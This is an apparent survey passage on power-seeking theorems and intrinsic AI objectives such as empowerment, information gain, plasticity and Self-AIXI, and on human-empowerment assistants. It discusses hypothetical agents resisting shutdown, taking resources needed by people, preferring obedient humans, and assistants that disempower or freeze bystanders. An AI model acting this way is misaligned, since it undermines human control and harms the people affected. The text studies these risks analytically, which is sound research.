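The count also depends on what a history includes. Suppose one button cuts an agent off from the world, so that its later button presses have no effect. If histories include only observations, pressing that button leaves one possible history, while staying connected leaves many. But the histories of universal agents also include their actions, so in a world without randomness both choices leave the same number of histories, and no majority of goals favors staying connected.

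The theorems fit the other intrinsic objectives better, since whether a program is intact, or how much empowerment a position offers, can be a property of the current state. But we already know the objectives of these agents, and of agents that seek information gain, so we can work out their behavior directly instead of counting the goals they might have had. A knowledge seeker would have reason to keep running because of what it has left to learn, even if shutdown were optimal for most other goals.

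### Objections from philosophy

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the proofs but denies that they give strong support to the fear that AI will disempower humanity. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

1. Power would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. They would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

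Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but Turner and colleagues' theorems concern only shutdown and keeping options open. They only conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad adds that an agent could seek POWER to help people, and that the theorems allow for an agent that shuts itself down because it thinks this is best.

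This objection is correct, and Turner and colleagues concede much of it. They write that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and that they don't yet understand when agents that seek POWER would disempower others. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that agents may tend to preserve their options. But Gallow argued that disempowering people might not preserve an agent's options, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

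Thorstad next objects to counting states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that an agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If the agent can stay in three places outside Dreamland and 97 inside it, 97% of the reassigned reward functions favor Dreamland. If the theorem predicts what agents will do, designers can easily make them harmless by adding a Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to its behavior.

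A defender of the theorems could reply that we should count only differences that might plausibly matter to an agent's goal, so Dreamland would count as a single state. That seems right, but it requires knowing something about the agent's goals, which the counting was supposed to make unnecessary. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default? (2025)* similarly concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but that it may predict little unless we know an agent's final goals.

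Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also argues that what most variants of an agent's values would favor tells us little about what a well-trained agent will do. He uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but he did not avoid robbery by luck, because his upbringing and capacity to learn made the swapped values unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of variants of his values that favor crime without making him more likely to commit one.

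The best reply comes from later work on how training produces agents. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumptions that agents are optimal and can observe everything. They required only that a decision-making process be "retargetable", meaning that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect it toward different outcomes. Turner's thesis adds that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. This work partly answers another of Thorstad's complaints, that the theorems model agents as clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to reason about whether they should. It doesn't answer his complaint about counting, because even if 999 of 1,000 settings lead an agent to resist shutdown, the danger still depends on how reliably its designers can find the remaining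 one.

Thorstad is fairly optimistic about that. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood the problem, but weaker evidence about what a system would do given the opportunity. Turner makes the same distinction in his thesis, arguing that an AI may know what people want without being motivated to do it. Thorstad accepts the distinction but thinks those who predict catastrophe have to show that the motivation will be missing.

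Information gain and empowerment contain no term for anyone's welfare, so an agent with only one of these objectives has no built-in concern for people. Thorstad discusses this case when he criticizes an earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which shows that an agent will take resources from any region it is indifferent to if it can profitably use them elsewhere. He finds this plausible but unsurprising, and compares agents that "care not a fig for humanity" to himself grinding coffee beans. His reassurances apply only to agents that also value people, which excludes a pure knowledge seeker or empowerment maximizer. How much such an agent would take still depends on its circumstances.

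### Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts itself

Hayashi and Takahashi's argument starts from an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. AIXI chooses each action by planning all its later actions too. Self-AIXI replaces most of this planning with a prediction of its own behavior. It keeps AIXI's mixture of possible environments, $\xi$, and adds a mixture of policies that it might be following:

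$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_\pi \omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

Here $\omega(\pi\mid h)$ is the probability the agent assigns to policy $\pi$ after observing its own actions so far. The agent estimates the value of each possible action, $Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)$, assuming it will afterward behave as $\zeta$ predicts, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose the left door leads to a reward of 3 and the right door leads to a lever that gives a reward of 10. If Self-AIXI predicts only a 20% chance that it will pull the lever, it values the right door at 2 and goes left. Once it has learned that it usually chooses well, it might raise that probability to 90%. It then values the right door at 9 and goes right. Catt and colleagues argued that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI.

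Hayashi and Takahashi add a term that compares $\zeta$ with the optimal policy, $\pi^*$:

$$\pi_S=\arg\max_a\left\{Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi^*(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)}\right\}$$

They present this as an established part of Self-AIXI in their abstract but as a proposal in their appendix, and setting $\lambda=0$ gives the original agent. They intend the term to pull the agent toward the optimal policy, but a positive $\lambda$ pushes it away. If the optimal policy chooses an action 90% of the time and $\zeta$ predicts 50%, that action loses $0.59\lambda$, while the alternative gains $1.61\lambda$. At one point in the appendix they make $\lambda$ negative, which would correct this. With either sign, the agent would need to know the optimal policy, which it is trying to learn.

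### From self-prediction to empowerment

The next step uses the lower bound on empowerment that researchers calculate with a decoder. Let $z$ be the agent's next few actions, $h$ its history before them and $h'$ its history afterward. The posterior $p(z\mid h')$ is the probability of those actions in light of what followed, and $q(z\mid h')$ is the decoder's guess at it. Averaged over what might happen,

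$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{q(z\mid h')}{p(z\mid h)}\right]= I(z;h'\mid h)-D\big(p(z\mid h')\,\|\,q(z\mid h')\big)$$

The left side is the bound. The right side contains the mutual information, whose maximum is empowerment, and the decoder's error. Hayashi and Takahashi replace the posterior with the optimal policy $\pi^*$, and the decoder's guess with the self-prediction $\zeta$. The error then becomes the divergence between $\pi^*$ and $\zeta$, summed over the steps. This divergence goes to zero as Self-AIXI approaches AIXI, so they conclude that a universal agent maximizes its "variational empowerment", their name for the best value of the bound. They infer that the agent seeks power intrinsically, in addition to any use power has for earning reward.

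### A tighter bound is not more power

Assume for now that the replacement is legitimate. Reducing the error brings the bound closer to the agent's empowerment, but it doesn't increase that empowerment. The robot in the locked 3-by-3 room shows the difference:

| Situation | Five-step empowerment | Decoder's error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door locked, decoder still learning | 3.17 bits | 1 bit | 2.17 bits |
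| Door locked, decoder perfect | 3.17 bits | 0 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Door unlocked, decoder perfect | 4.75 bits | 0 bits | 4.75 bits |

Learning raises the bound by 1 bit without changing the robot's options. The robot gains power only by unlocking the door, and a better decoder gives it no reason to do that.

The two quantities can even move in opposite directions. Suppose the robot is rewarded only for standing in a closet where the door locks behind it and its actions have no effect. The optimal policy is to walk in. As Self-AIXI learns this policy and learns to predict itself, the divergence falls to zero, and its empowerment also falls, from 5.93 bits on the open floor to 0. Hayashi and Takahashi write that maximizing reward often requires states in which the agent can keep or expand its control. That may well be true, but it is the instrumental explanation they set out to go beyond.

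Their claim that the divergence disappears also needs more support. The result they cite shows that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's, but two agents can earn the same reward in different ways. For example, if two doors each give a reward of 3, an agent that always picks the left door earns as much as one that always picks the right, even though their policies always differ.

### A policy is not a posterior

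A policy gives the probability of an action before the agent sees its result. The posterior gives the probability afterward, and mutual information measures the difference between the two. Suppose the agent chooses at random among the lever's four positions, each of which lights its own lamp. Each position has a probability of 1/4 before the agent acts. Once a lamp is on, the position that lights it has a probability of 1. The ratio of 1 to 1/4 is 4, and its base-2 logarithm gives 2 bits. If we used the policy in place of the posterior, we would compare 1/4 with 1/4 and get 0 bits, even though the agent controls the lamps perfectly.

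Over several steps, the policy can respond to what the agent has observed, so the result needn't be zero. But it then measures how much the agent's observations influence its actions, which is the reverse of empowerment. A robot that always turned toward the latest sound would score well even if its actions had no effect on its surroundings.

Hayashi and Takahashi's histories also include the agent's own actions, so every sequence of actions counts as a different outcome, even in a locked room. A valid derivation would have to exclude the actions from the later observation and infer them from their effects, as an ordinary decoder does. The self-prediction $\zeta$ can't do this because it predicts actions from what came before them, not from their results.

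### What later work has changed

In slides from May 2025, two months after Hayashi and Takahashi last revised their paper, Hayashi (2025) drew a stronger conclusion, that an agent can't reach AIXI's level without maximizing empowerment, so building artificial general intelligence means giving AI agents more autonomy. This conflicts with the paper's own mathematics. Setting $\lambda=0$ removes the penalty and leaves the original Self-AIXI, and the paper relies on the result that this agent approaches AIXI without such a penalty.

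That result requires Self-AIXI's real policy to be among those the agent considers when it predicts itself, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) objects that Catt and colleagues never constructed such a set of policies. Its own theorems about Self-AIXI use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also finds assumptions in the original proof unjustified and proposes a different repair, in which the agent takes a random action a small fraction of the time. The agent's performance then comes close to optimal in the long run. These repairs could strengthen the case for Self-AIXI's convergence, but they wouldn't show that better self-prediction means greater empowerment.

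### The curious scientist

Hayashi and Takahashi warn that even an AI scientist that seeks truth "purely out of intellectual curiosity" could become dangerous. They imagine an agent choosing between a region where it has many possible actions and one where it has few, with the same short-term reward in both. An agent that seeks empowerment prefers the first region, but only because its objective rewards control. The example doesn't show that a curious agent shares that objective.

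Suppose a scientist that maximizes information gain can spend the day in a workshop or an observatory. In the workshop it can make 1,000 different objects, all of which it already understands. In the observatory it can only watch, but it expects to learn 5 bits. The workshop offers about 10 bits of empowerment but no new information, so the scientist chooses the observatory, while an empowerment maximizer would choose the workshop.

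The scientist may still go to the workshop to build a better telescope, and it may resist anyone who tries to take the telescope away, so the warning is reasonable even though its derivation fails. But the scientist wants the telescope as a means to observations. If people gave it the same observations without control of the telescope, it would lose nothing it values, whereas an empowerment maximizer would still want the controls.

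## Survival, learning and control compared in one small environment

The example of the scientist choosing between a workshop and an observatory compared only two objectives. A slightly larger example can compare survival, learning, surprise and control, using numbers small enough to check by hand.

### Four places

An agent chooses one of four places and stays there for ten steps:

- The off state deletes the agent's program, and nothing happens there.
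- The workshop has a machine with four buttons. The agent already knows which object each button makes, and it can press any of them at every step.
- The archive offers no choices. It shows a report that reveals which of eight equally likely hypotheses about the world is true, and then shows the same report at every later step.
- The screen offers no choices either. It shows three new random bits at every step, which have nothing to do with the hypotheses.

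| Place | Survival utility per step | Information gain | Observation entropy | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off state | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1/2 |
| Workshop | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 4/5 |
| Archive | 1 | 3 bits, once | 3 bits, once | 0 bits | 1/2 |
| Screen | 1 | 0 bits | 3 bits per step | 0 bits | 1/2 |

These numbers depend on a few assumptions. The survival column follows Ring and Orseau, whose agent scores 1 while its code is intact. Taken literally, their formula would also give 1 to an unplugged machine, so the survival score for the off state depends on that state deleting the program. Observation entropy is 0 in the workshop because the agent knows which button it has pressed. The empowerment values cover one step ahead, starting inside each place.

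For POWER, every outcome has a random reward between 0 and 1, as in the examples of Turner and colleagues. The off state, the archive and the screen each count as a dead end. In the workshop, the agent can keep making whichever of the four objects has the highest reward, and the largest of the four rewards averages 4/5. With seven outcomes in all, a randomly chosen reward function has its highest reward in the workshop with probability 4/7 and in the off state with probability 1/7.

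The survival agent avoids the off state and is indifferent among the other three places. KL-KSA, the knowledge seeker that maximizes information gain, chooses the archive. The entropy seeker chooses the screen, where it expects 30 bits over ten steps, compared with 3 in the archive. If it stayed for only one step, the screen and the archive would tie. The empowerment maximizer chooses the workshop.

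If its first choice, the archive, is closed, the knowledge seeker has no preference among the remaining places, including the off state. The empowerment maximizer is equally indifferent if its first choice, the workshop, is closed. Only the survival agent always ranks the off state below everything else.

Csaky (2026) proves in *Prediction and Empowerment* that the gap between learning and control can be arbitrarily large. For any number of bits, there is a world where an agent can identify that much hidden information but has no empowerment, and another where it has that much empowerment but learns nothing.

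### When learning requires control

If we change one rule so that the only door to the archive is inside the workshop, an agent that holds the workshop can enter the archive, read the report and come back.

The survival agent is still indifferent between the workshop and the screen, and the entropy seeker still prefers the screen. But locking a single door is enough to make the knowledge seeker seek power instrumentally. It switches to the workshop, which teaches it nothing, because that is now the only way to get the 3 bits in the archive.

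Whether a knowledge seeker takes the workshop also depends on how far ahead it plans. If it looks only one step ahead, it expects to gain 0 bits from any action, so it has no reason to take the workshop. Csaky calculated the outcome in a similar case, where an agent had to prepare a sensor before it could identify a 4-bit secret. The agent that maximized one-step information gain succeeded 6.2% of the time, no better than a blind guess among 16 possibilities. An agent that also got credit for making the sensor available always succeeded. Curious agents that plan further ahead may therefore seek more control, even if their objective stays the same.

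Suppose the knowledge seeker has read the report and can choose again among the places, and that keeping the workshop carries a penalty equivalent to 0.1 bits per step. The knowledge seeker leaves because it has nothing more to learn there. The empowerment maximizer stays because the archive door gives it a fifth option, which raises its empowerment from 2 bits to $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$. Reading the report doesn't change how much it values that option.

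### A person who needs the workshop

Suppose a person also needs the workshop and can't share it. The table shows what each agent would lose by leaving it to them.

| Objective | Archive open to everyone | Archive behind the workshop, not yet read | Archive behind the workshop, already read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Information gain | Nothing | 3 bits | Nothing |
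| Observation entropy | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Empowerment | 2 bits per step | 2.32 bits per step | 2.32 bits per step |

None of these objectives makes the person's need for the workshop a reason for the agent to leave it free. The entropy seeker leaves it free only because it would rather watch the screen. The survival agent is indifferent, so it might or might not take the workshop. It would go elsewhere if a dispute carried even a small risk of deletion, but it would have a reason to take the workshop first if the person could use it to build an off switch.

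The knowledge seeker needs the workshop for only two steps, one to take it and one to read the report. If it values a bit equally no matter when it arrives, it can let the person go first. If each step of delay reduces the value of a bit by 10%, waiting eight steps would cut the report's value from 3 bits to about 1.29, so the agent would rather not wait.

The person could also read the report and tell the agent what it says. If the agent trusts them completely, it no longer needs the workshop. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that they will name a wrong hypothesis, with each wrong one equally likely, their answer gives it about 2.25 bits of information. The agent can then still gain about 0.75 bits by checking for itself.

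The empowerment maximizer is the hardest to satisfy because its objective favors having the workshop at every step. With the archive open to everyone, it would lose nothing if the person made whatever object it requested and showed it the result, because it would still control which of the four objects it saw. It therefore has a reason to leave the workshop to an obedient person, but not to one with plans of their own.

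### Plasticity, the mirror of empowerment

David Abel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, give a general account of this relationship in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. They define an agent's plasticity as how much its observations influence its actions. If $\lambda$ is an agent and $e$ an environment,

$$\mathfrak{P}(\lambda,\mathcal E)=\max_{e\in\mathcal E} I(O\to A), \qquad \mathfrak{E}(\Lambda,e)=\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda} I(A\to O)$$

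The arrows stand for directed information, the measure used in closed-loop empowerment. Plasticity takes the maximum over a set of environments $\mathcal E$ and empowerment over a set of agents $\Lambda$. Abel and colleagues extend directed information to actions and observations from any two stretches of time. An agent that follows a fixed script, such as always taking the same action, has no plasticity.

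The agent and the environment each receive signals and send signals back, so the definitions also work with their roles reversed. Abel and colleagues prove that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity, and that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. In their example of two poker players, Alice and Bob, the more chips Alice has, the more bets she can make and the more her play can influence Bob's. If the environment is a person, an agent that maximizes its own empowerment maximizes how much that person's behavior responds to the agent, which is why it prefers the obedient person in the workshop.

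Their second result is a trade-off between empowerment and plasticity. For a given agent and environment, over the same stretches of time, the sum of the two can't exceed the information that the actions can carry or that the observations can carry, whichever is smaller. The proof relies on a conservation law, under which all the information that actions and observations share flows either from actions to observations or from observations to actions. An agent that presses one of four buttons ten times has at most 20 bits to divide between influencing its environment and being influenced by it.

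Abel and colleagues describe a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end the lever does nothing and a coin toss sets the light, while at the other end the mouse fully controls the light. Suppose the lever in the middle room works half the time, and a coin toss sets the light the other half. The light then matches the lever 75% of the time. Of the light's 1 bit of entropy, about 0.19 bits come from the mouse and 0.81 from chance.

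Plasticity isn't the same as learning, so the theorem doesn't imply a trade-off between control and curiosity. It limits how much an agent can act on what it sees while also acting independently of it, not how much the agent can know. Suppose the agent in the workshop can see the archive's report on the wall while it presses buttons at random. It gains 3 bits of information and has 2 bits of influence per step, but it has no plasticity because what it has read doesn't affect which buttons it presses.

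The theorem also limits how much influence an agent exerts in a place, not how much is possible there. If the agent always makes the object that matches the last pattern on a screen, its measured influence is zero because the patterns already predict the objects. But it could still make any of the four objects, so the workshop's capacity is still 2 bits.

Plasticity also differs from information gain in the archive. Each of the eight possible archives always shows one fixed report. Abel and colleagues point out that an agent has no plasticity in a deterministic environment, because nothing there could have turned out differently. The largest plasticity over all eight archives is therefore still zero. By contrast, if the agent had four buttons at the screen that did nothing, it could use them to copy two of the three random bits at every step. It would then have 2 bits of plasticity but gain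 no knowledge. As Csaky's *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) notes, high plasticity can reflect mere reaction instead of learning.

*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) works out how an agent that maximizes plasticity would behave. In one test, the agent could cross one bridge to a room where every action led to a random position, or another bridge to a room where it could move freely. It went to the random room. In a smaller world with two states and two actions, it ended up with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. Like the entropy seeker, such an agent would choose the screen and leave the archive alone.

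Abel and colleagues recommend balancing plasticity and empowerment, because an agent with too little plasticity can't adapt and one with too little empowerment can't control its environment. They add that an agent could alternate between the two, since the trade-off applies only within the same period. An agent could also get more of both by raising their shared limit. Csaky derives a similar limit for agents whose actions and observations share one narrow channel, and suggests widening the channel or splitting it in two. An agent designed to maximize both quantities would therefore have a reason to acquire more sensors and more ways to act.

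### One drive or two?

Kiefer argues that several theories of intrinsic motivation are variations on one principle, constrained entropy maximization. An agent seeks variety, but only variety that meets some further condition. Empowerment fits this description because it counts only the variety in observations that the agent's own actions produce. Information gain fits too, since its expected value is the mutual information between the observation and the hypothesis that is true. The two objectives therefore have the same form but count different sources of variety, and neither counts noise, as the entropy seeker does. The next table separates the three sources for an agent that presses the workshop's buttons at random:

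| Place | Variety in the first observation | From the agent's actions | From the unknown hypothesis | From noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off state | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Workshop | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Archive | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Screen | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |

Kiefer goes further and argues that active inference, without its preferences for particular outcomes, leads to much the same behavior as empowerment. Without those preferences, the agent is driven to gain information about hidden states. Kiefer reasons that because agents choose their states by acting, they also maximize the information between their actions and observations. This argument holds only for states that the agent can choose. The agent in the archive gains 3 bits about a hidden state, but it has no empowerment because it can't choose which hypothesis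 is true.

The third theory that Kiefer considers is the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards an agent for varied actions and varied states:

$$\alpha\,H(A\mid s)+\beta\,H(S'\mid s,a)$$

Here $A$ is the agent's choice of action, $a$ is the action it takes, $s$ is the current state, $S'$ is the next state, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. With $\alpha=1$, the workshop is worth 2 at each step and the screen is worth $3\beta$, so the agent chooses the workshop if $\beta$ is below 2/3 and the screen if $\beta$ is above 2/3. Kiefer notes that the main experiments used $\beta=0$, and that a negative $\beta$ approximates empowerment. The same formula can therefore describe an agent that seeks control or one that seeks noise, depending on the weights the designer chooses.

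The agent's behavior also depends on how the formula treats death. The formula's supporters say that such agents stay alive because death ends all variety, as the off state does in the example. Kiefer objects that when a real organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down, and the entropy of the whole system rises. An agent that maximizes entropy without constraints should therefore be drawn to death. It avoids death only if the theory already treats the agent as separate from the world, with its own set of actions, so its tendency to survive comes partly from where the designer drew that boundary.

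Curiosity and empowerment are easier to confuse when an agent doesn't yet know what its actions do. Suppose the workshop's buttons have no labels, and each makes a different one of the four objects. There are 24 ways to match buttons to objects, so the agent can gain about 4.58 bits of information by pressing three buttons and working out the fourth. That is more than it can learn in the archive, so the knowledge seeker now chooses the workshop too. The empowerment maximizer also needs to learn what the buttons do, because it can't control which object it gets until then. The two agents could behave identically for three steps, after which the knowledge seeker has nothing left to learn in the workshop and the empowerment maximizer can choose which object to make.

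People show signs of this difference. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) measured information gain and empowerment while adults, children and AI agents explored a game. People's information gain per episode fell as they used up the easiest observations to reach, but their empowerment kept rising at a steady rate. We can't tell from this whether they wanted control for its own sake, since control also helps a player make progress.

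The overlap gives designers a practical reason to combine empowerment and information gain. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) tried adding and multiplying them, partly because an agent needs a good model of the world to calculate its empowerment, and information gain improves that model. In the original four-place example, the product is zero everywhere because no place offers both, so the agent would have no reason to avoid even the off state. The sum over ten steps is 20 bits for the workshop and 3 for the archive, so the agent would take the workshop and keep it. If information gain had seven times the weight, the agent would go to the archive first, but after reading the report it would want the workshop if it could still get there.

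## Giving an AI the goal of empowering humans

In the workshop example, no objective gave the agent a reason to make way for a person who needed the room. One proposed remedy keeps the measure of empowerment and changes whose options count. An AI with the goal of human empowerment takes the action that leaves a person with the most control:

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathfrak{E}_{human}(s')$$

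If a person is in the locked 3-by-3 room, this AI has a reason to unlock the door even if it doesn't know where they want to go, because unlocking it raises the person's five-step empowerment from 3.17 to 4.75 bits.

In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed this goal in *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to protect people from harm, obey them and preserve itself, in that order. A robot would need a good grasp of language to know what "harm" means. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe it, Salge and Polani wanted a substitute that didn't depend on language, and combined three heuristics based on empowerment. The first keeps the person's empowerment high. The other two concern the person's influence over the robot and the robot's own empowerment, and correspond roughly to obedience and self-preservation. Because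 this version still gave some weight to the robot's own empowerment, it kept some built-in power-seeking. Later versions mostly leave the robot's empowerment out.

### Helping without guessing the goal

Assistive robots usually infer a person's goal from their behavior and then help them reach it. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"), tried human empowerment instead, and tested it with real users. They describe someone whose way down a hallway is blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the other end or clear a path, and they prefer the second because the person stays in control. Their assistant's reward is

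$$R = R_{original} + c\,\mathfrak{E}_{human}$$

where the first term covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and $c$ sets the weight of the person's empowerment.

In the first experiment, a simulated person walks toward a goal on a grid but can't move the heavy blocks in the way. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the goal. The table gives results for 100 trials in which the person started in the center with a block on each side.

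| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two wrong candidates | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every tile as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited next to it, which gave the assistant no new information about the goal, so neither of them moved again. The empowerment maximizer avoided this kind of error because it didn't guess the goal, but the person took nearly twice as long with it as with a goal-inference assistant whose candidate goals included the true one.

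In the user study, people played a spacecraft-landing game with an AI copilot that could adjust their commands. Exact empowerment takes too long to calculate during a game, so Du and colleagues rewarded the copilot for a rough substitute, the variance of the states the craft could end up in. The copilot learned to stabilize the craft, and players landed successfully more often.

### The argument that long-term goals converge

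These assistants help with one task at a time, but Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, proposes human empowerment as nearly the whole goal of a very advanced AI. His argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that almost every long-term goal leads an agent to seek options first. If that is true, an AI doesn't need a detailed model of what people value, because it can give them options, which they would want whatever their values. He also argues that any error in a model of someone's values grows as those values change, while options stay just as useful.

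In the discussion below the essay, he writes the claim as a limit. Here $V(w_t)$ is the value a person places on the state of the world at time $t$, $P(w_t)$ is their power in that state, and $\beta$ is their discount rate. As $\beta$ approaches 1 and the person becomes very patient, the plan that maximizes $\sum_t \beta^t P(w_t)$ should approach the plan that maximizes $\sum_t \beta^t V(w_t)$, for a wide class of values.

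Maximizing a person's options can conflict with what they value. Suppose a person can take a holiday now or save the money, and each year of saving makes the eventual holiday 20% better. If they discount next year by 5%, waiting a year is worth 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14 times as much as going now, so they save, and an assistant that maximizes their options would also have them save. But the calculation gives the same result every year, so a person who always follows it never takes a holiday. Someone who values holidays has to stop saving at some point, but the assistant would always favor more saving because it scores only the ability to take a holiday.

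Charlie Steiner raised a similar objection in the comments. He argues that an AI that only wants him to be powerful doesn't care what he would use the power for. It even has a reason to stop him from using it, or to change him into someone who wants power for its own sake. He compares people's values to rivers that all run into the same ocean, where nobody can tell which river the water came from.

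Cannell replies that long-term empowerment and a person's values diverge only if the person is impatient or doesn't plan far ahead. He adds that much apparent spending converts one kind of power into another, as when someone spends money on an evening with friends and gains influence among them. For spending that doesn't, such as an expensive meal eaten alone, he would have the AI learn people's short-term wants and use empowerment for the long term, which is why the title says "almost". This is a large concession, because the proposal was supposed to make learning people's values unnecessary. He may be right, though, that short-term wants are easier to learn. Impatience also doesn't explain the holiday example, where greater patience makes the person save for longer.

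Other commenters pointed out cases in which people want fewer options, or options of a particular kind:

- **Commitments.** Tourists board a submarine, and protesters have themselves tied to trees. One commenter noted that in the landing game, a copilot with too much weight on empowerment overrode the player and hovered, because a craft that has landed has fewer places to go. Cannell answers that this is a matter of setting the weight, and that the game is too short to show convergence. If fuel were limited and the pilot had years to live after landing, landing would preserve more options. That deals with the spacecraft but not with the protesters, who give up their freedom of movement on purpose.
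- **Dangerous options.** A person might want to be unable to destroy the sun with a typo, or might want other people to hold power because they expect power to corrupt them.
- **The end of life.** A commenter called JenniferRM asked how the AI would respond if, after 500 years of life, she decided to die. Cannell replied that it wouldn't want her to give up, and later argued that any well-aligned AI would prevent suicide, since nearly everyone who wants to die would rather have their suffering removed. Another commenter pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia. People disagree about this question, but an AI that maximizes an individual's empowerment would always give the same answer, because death reduces empowerment to zero.
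- **Control that nobody can use.** An AI could put a person in front of a box that encrypts whatever they do and lets the result decide the fate of the universe. Their actions would then have enormous influence, but they couldn't steer it toward anything they wanted.

Cannell himself reports an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant was supposed to keep a leader's choices open. With a short planning horizon, the assistant blocked the leader from entering a tunnel that offered few choices but had a large reward at the end. With a longer horizon, it opened a door for the leader and moved aside. This supports Cannell's view that some failures come from shortsightedness. It also shows that an assistant can be paternalistic without having any opinion about what is good for people.

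### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code while a person types. These assistants often start well and then write a long stretch of code based on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write only the predictable part and leave the next real decision to the programmer.

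It needs only finished programs as training data. The method cuts a program at a random point and asks a language model how likely each stretch of the following text is. It then trains the assistant to suggest the longest stretch $\ell$ that satisfies

$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell\mid \text{program so far})<\eta$$

With $\eta=0.32$, the stretch must have a probability above about 80%. Suppose the next four tokens, or pieces of text, have probabilities of 95%, 95%, 90% and 50%. The first three have a combined probability of about 81%, and adding the fourth lowers it to about 41%, so the assistant learns to suggest three tokens and stop.

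Ellis and colleagues first had a language model, Gemma 3, play the programmer on 554 competition problems. Compared with ordinary training on the same programs, Empower nearly tripled the success rate on average. Gemma had also written the training programs, so the assistant had learned to predict the same model it later worked with, but the advantage in success rate held when a different model played the programmer.

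They also ran a study in which 18 people tried Empower and an untrained assistant with suggestions of at most 20 tokens, without knowing which was which.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
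| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People evidently liked an assistant that interrupted less, but it is less clear that empowerment explains the result. The threshold is based on an estimate of how unpredictable the programmer's next text is, which is only an upper limit on how much that text can influence the rest of the program. The method treats a typo like a design decision because both are hard to predict. The assistant also learns by imitating finished text and never plans how to give the programmer more options, so the study can't show what an AI would do if it did plan this.

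### What happens to bystanders

An assistant that considers only one person's options treats everyone else as part of the environment. Claire Yang and colleagues measured the effect of this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (first titled *When Empowerment Disempowers*). Their test puts a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes, where the user and the bystander each move toward their own goals. The bystander counts as disempowered if they have less influence over where they will be three steps later with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random.

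Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and trained each kind with two objectives. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost power.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
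| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them never helped the user.

The choice of objective mattered most when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal, and that freezing removes this noise. The empowerment maximizer assumes the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's options, so it already allows for the interference. If that is right, its restraint comes from how it models the bystander, and an assistant that predicted the bystander accurately might find more reasons to freeze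 them.

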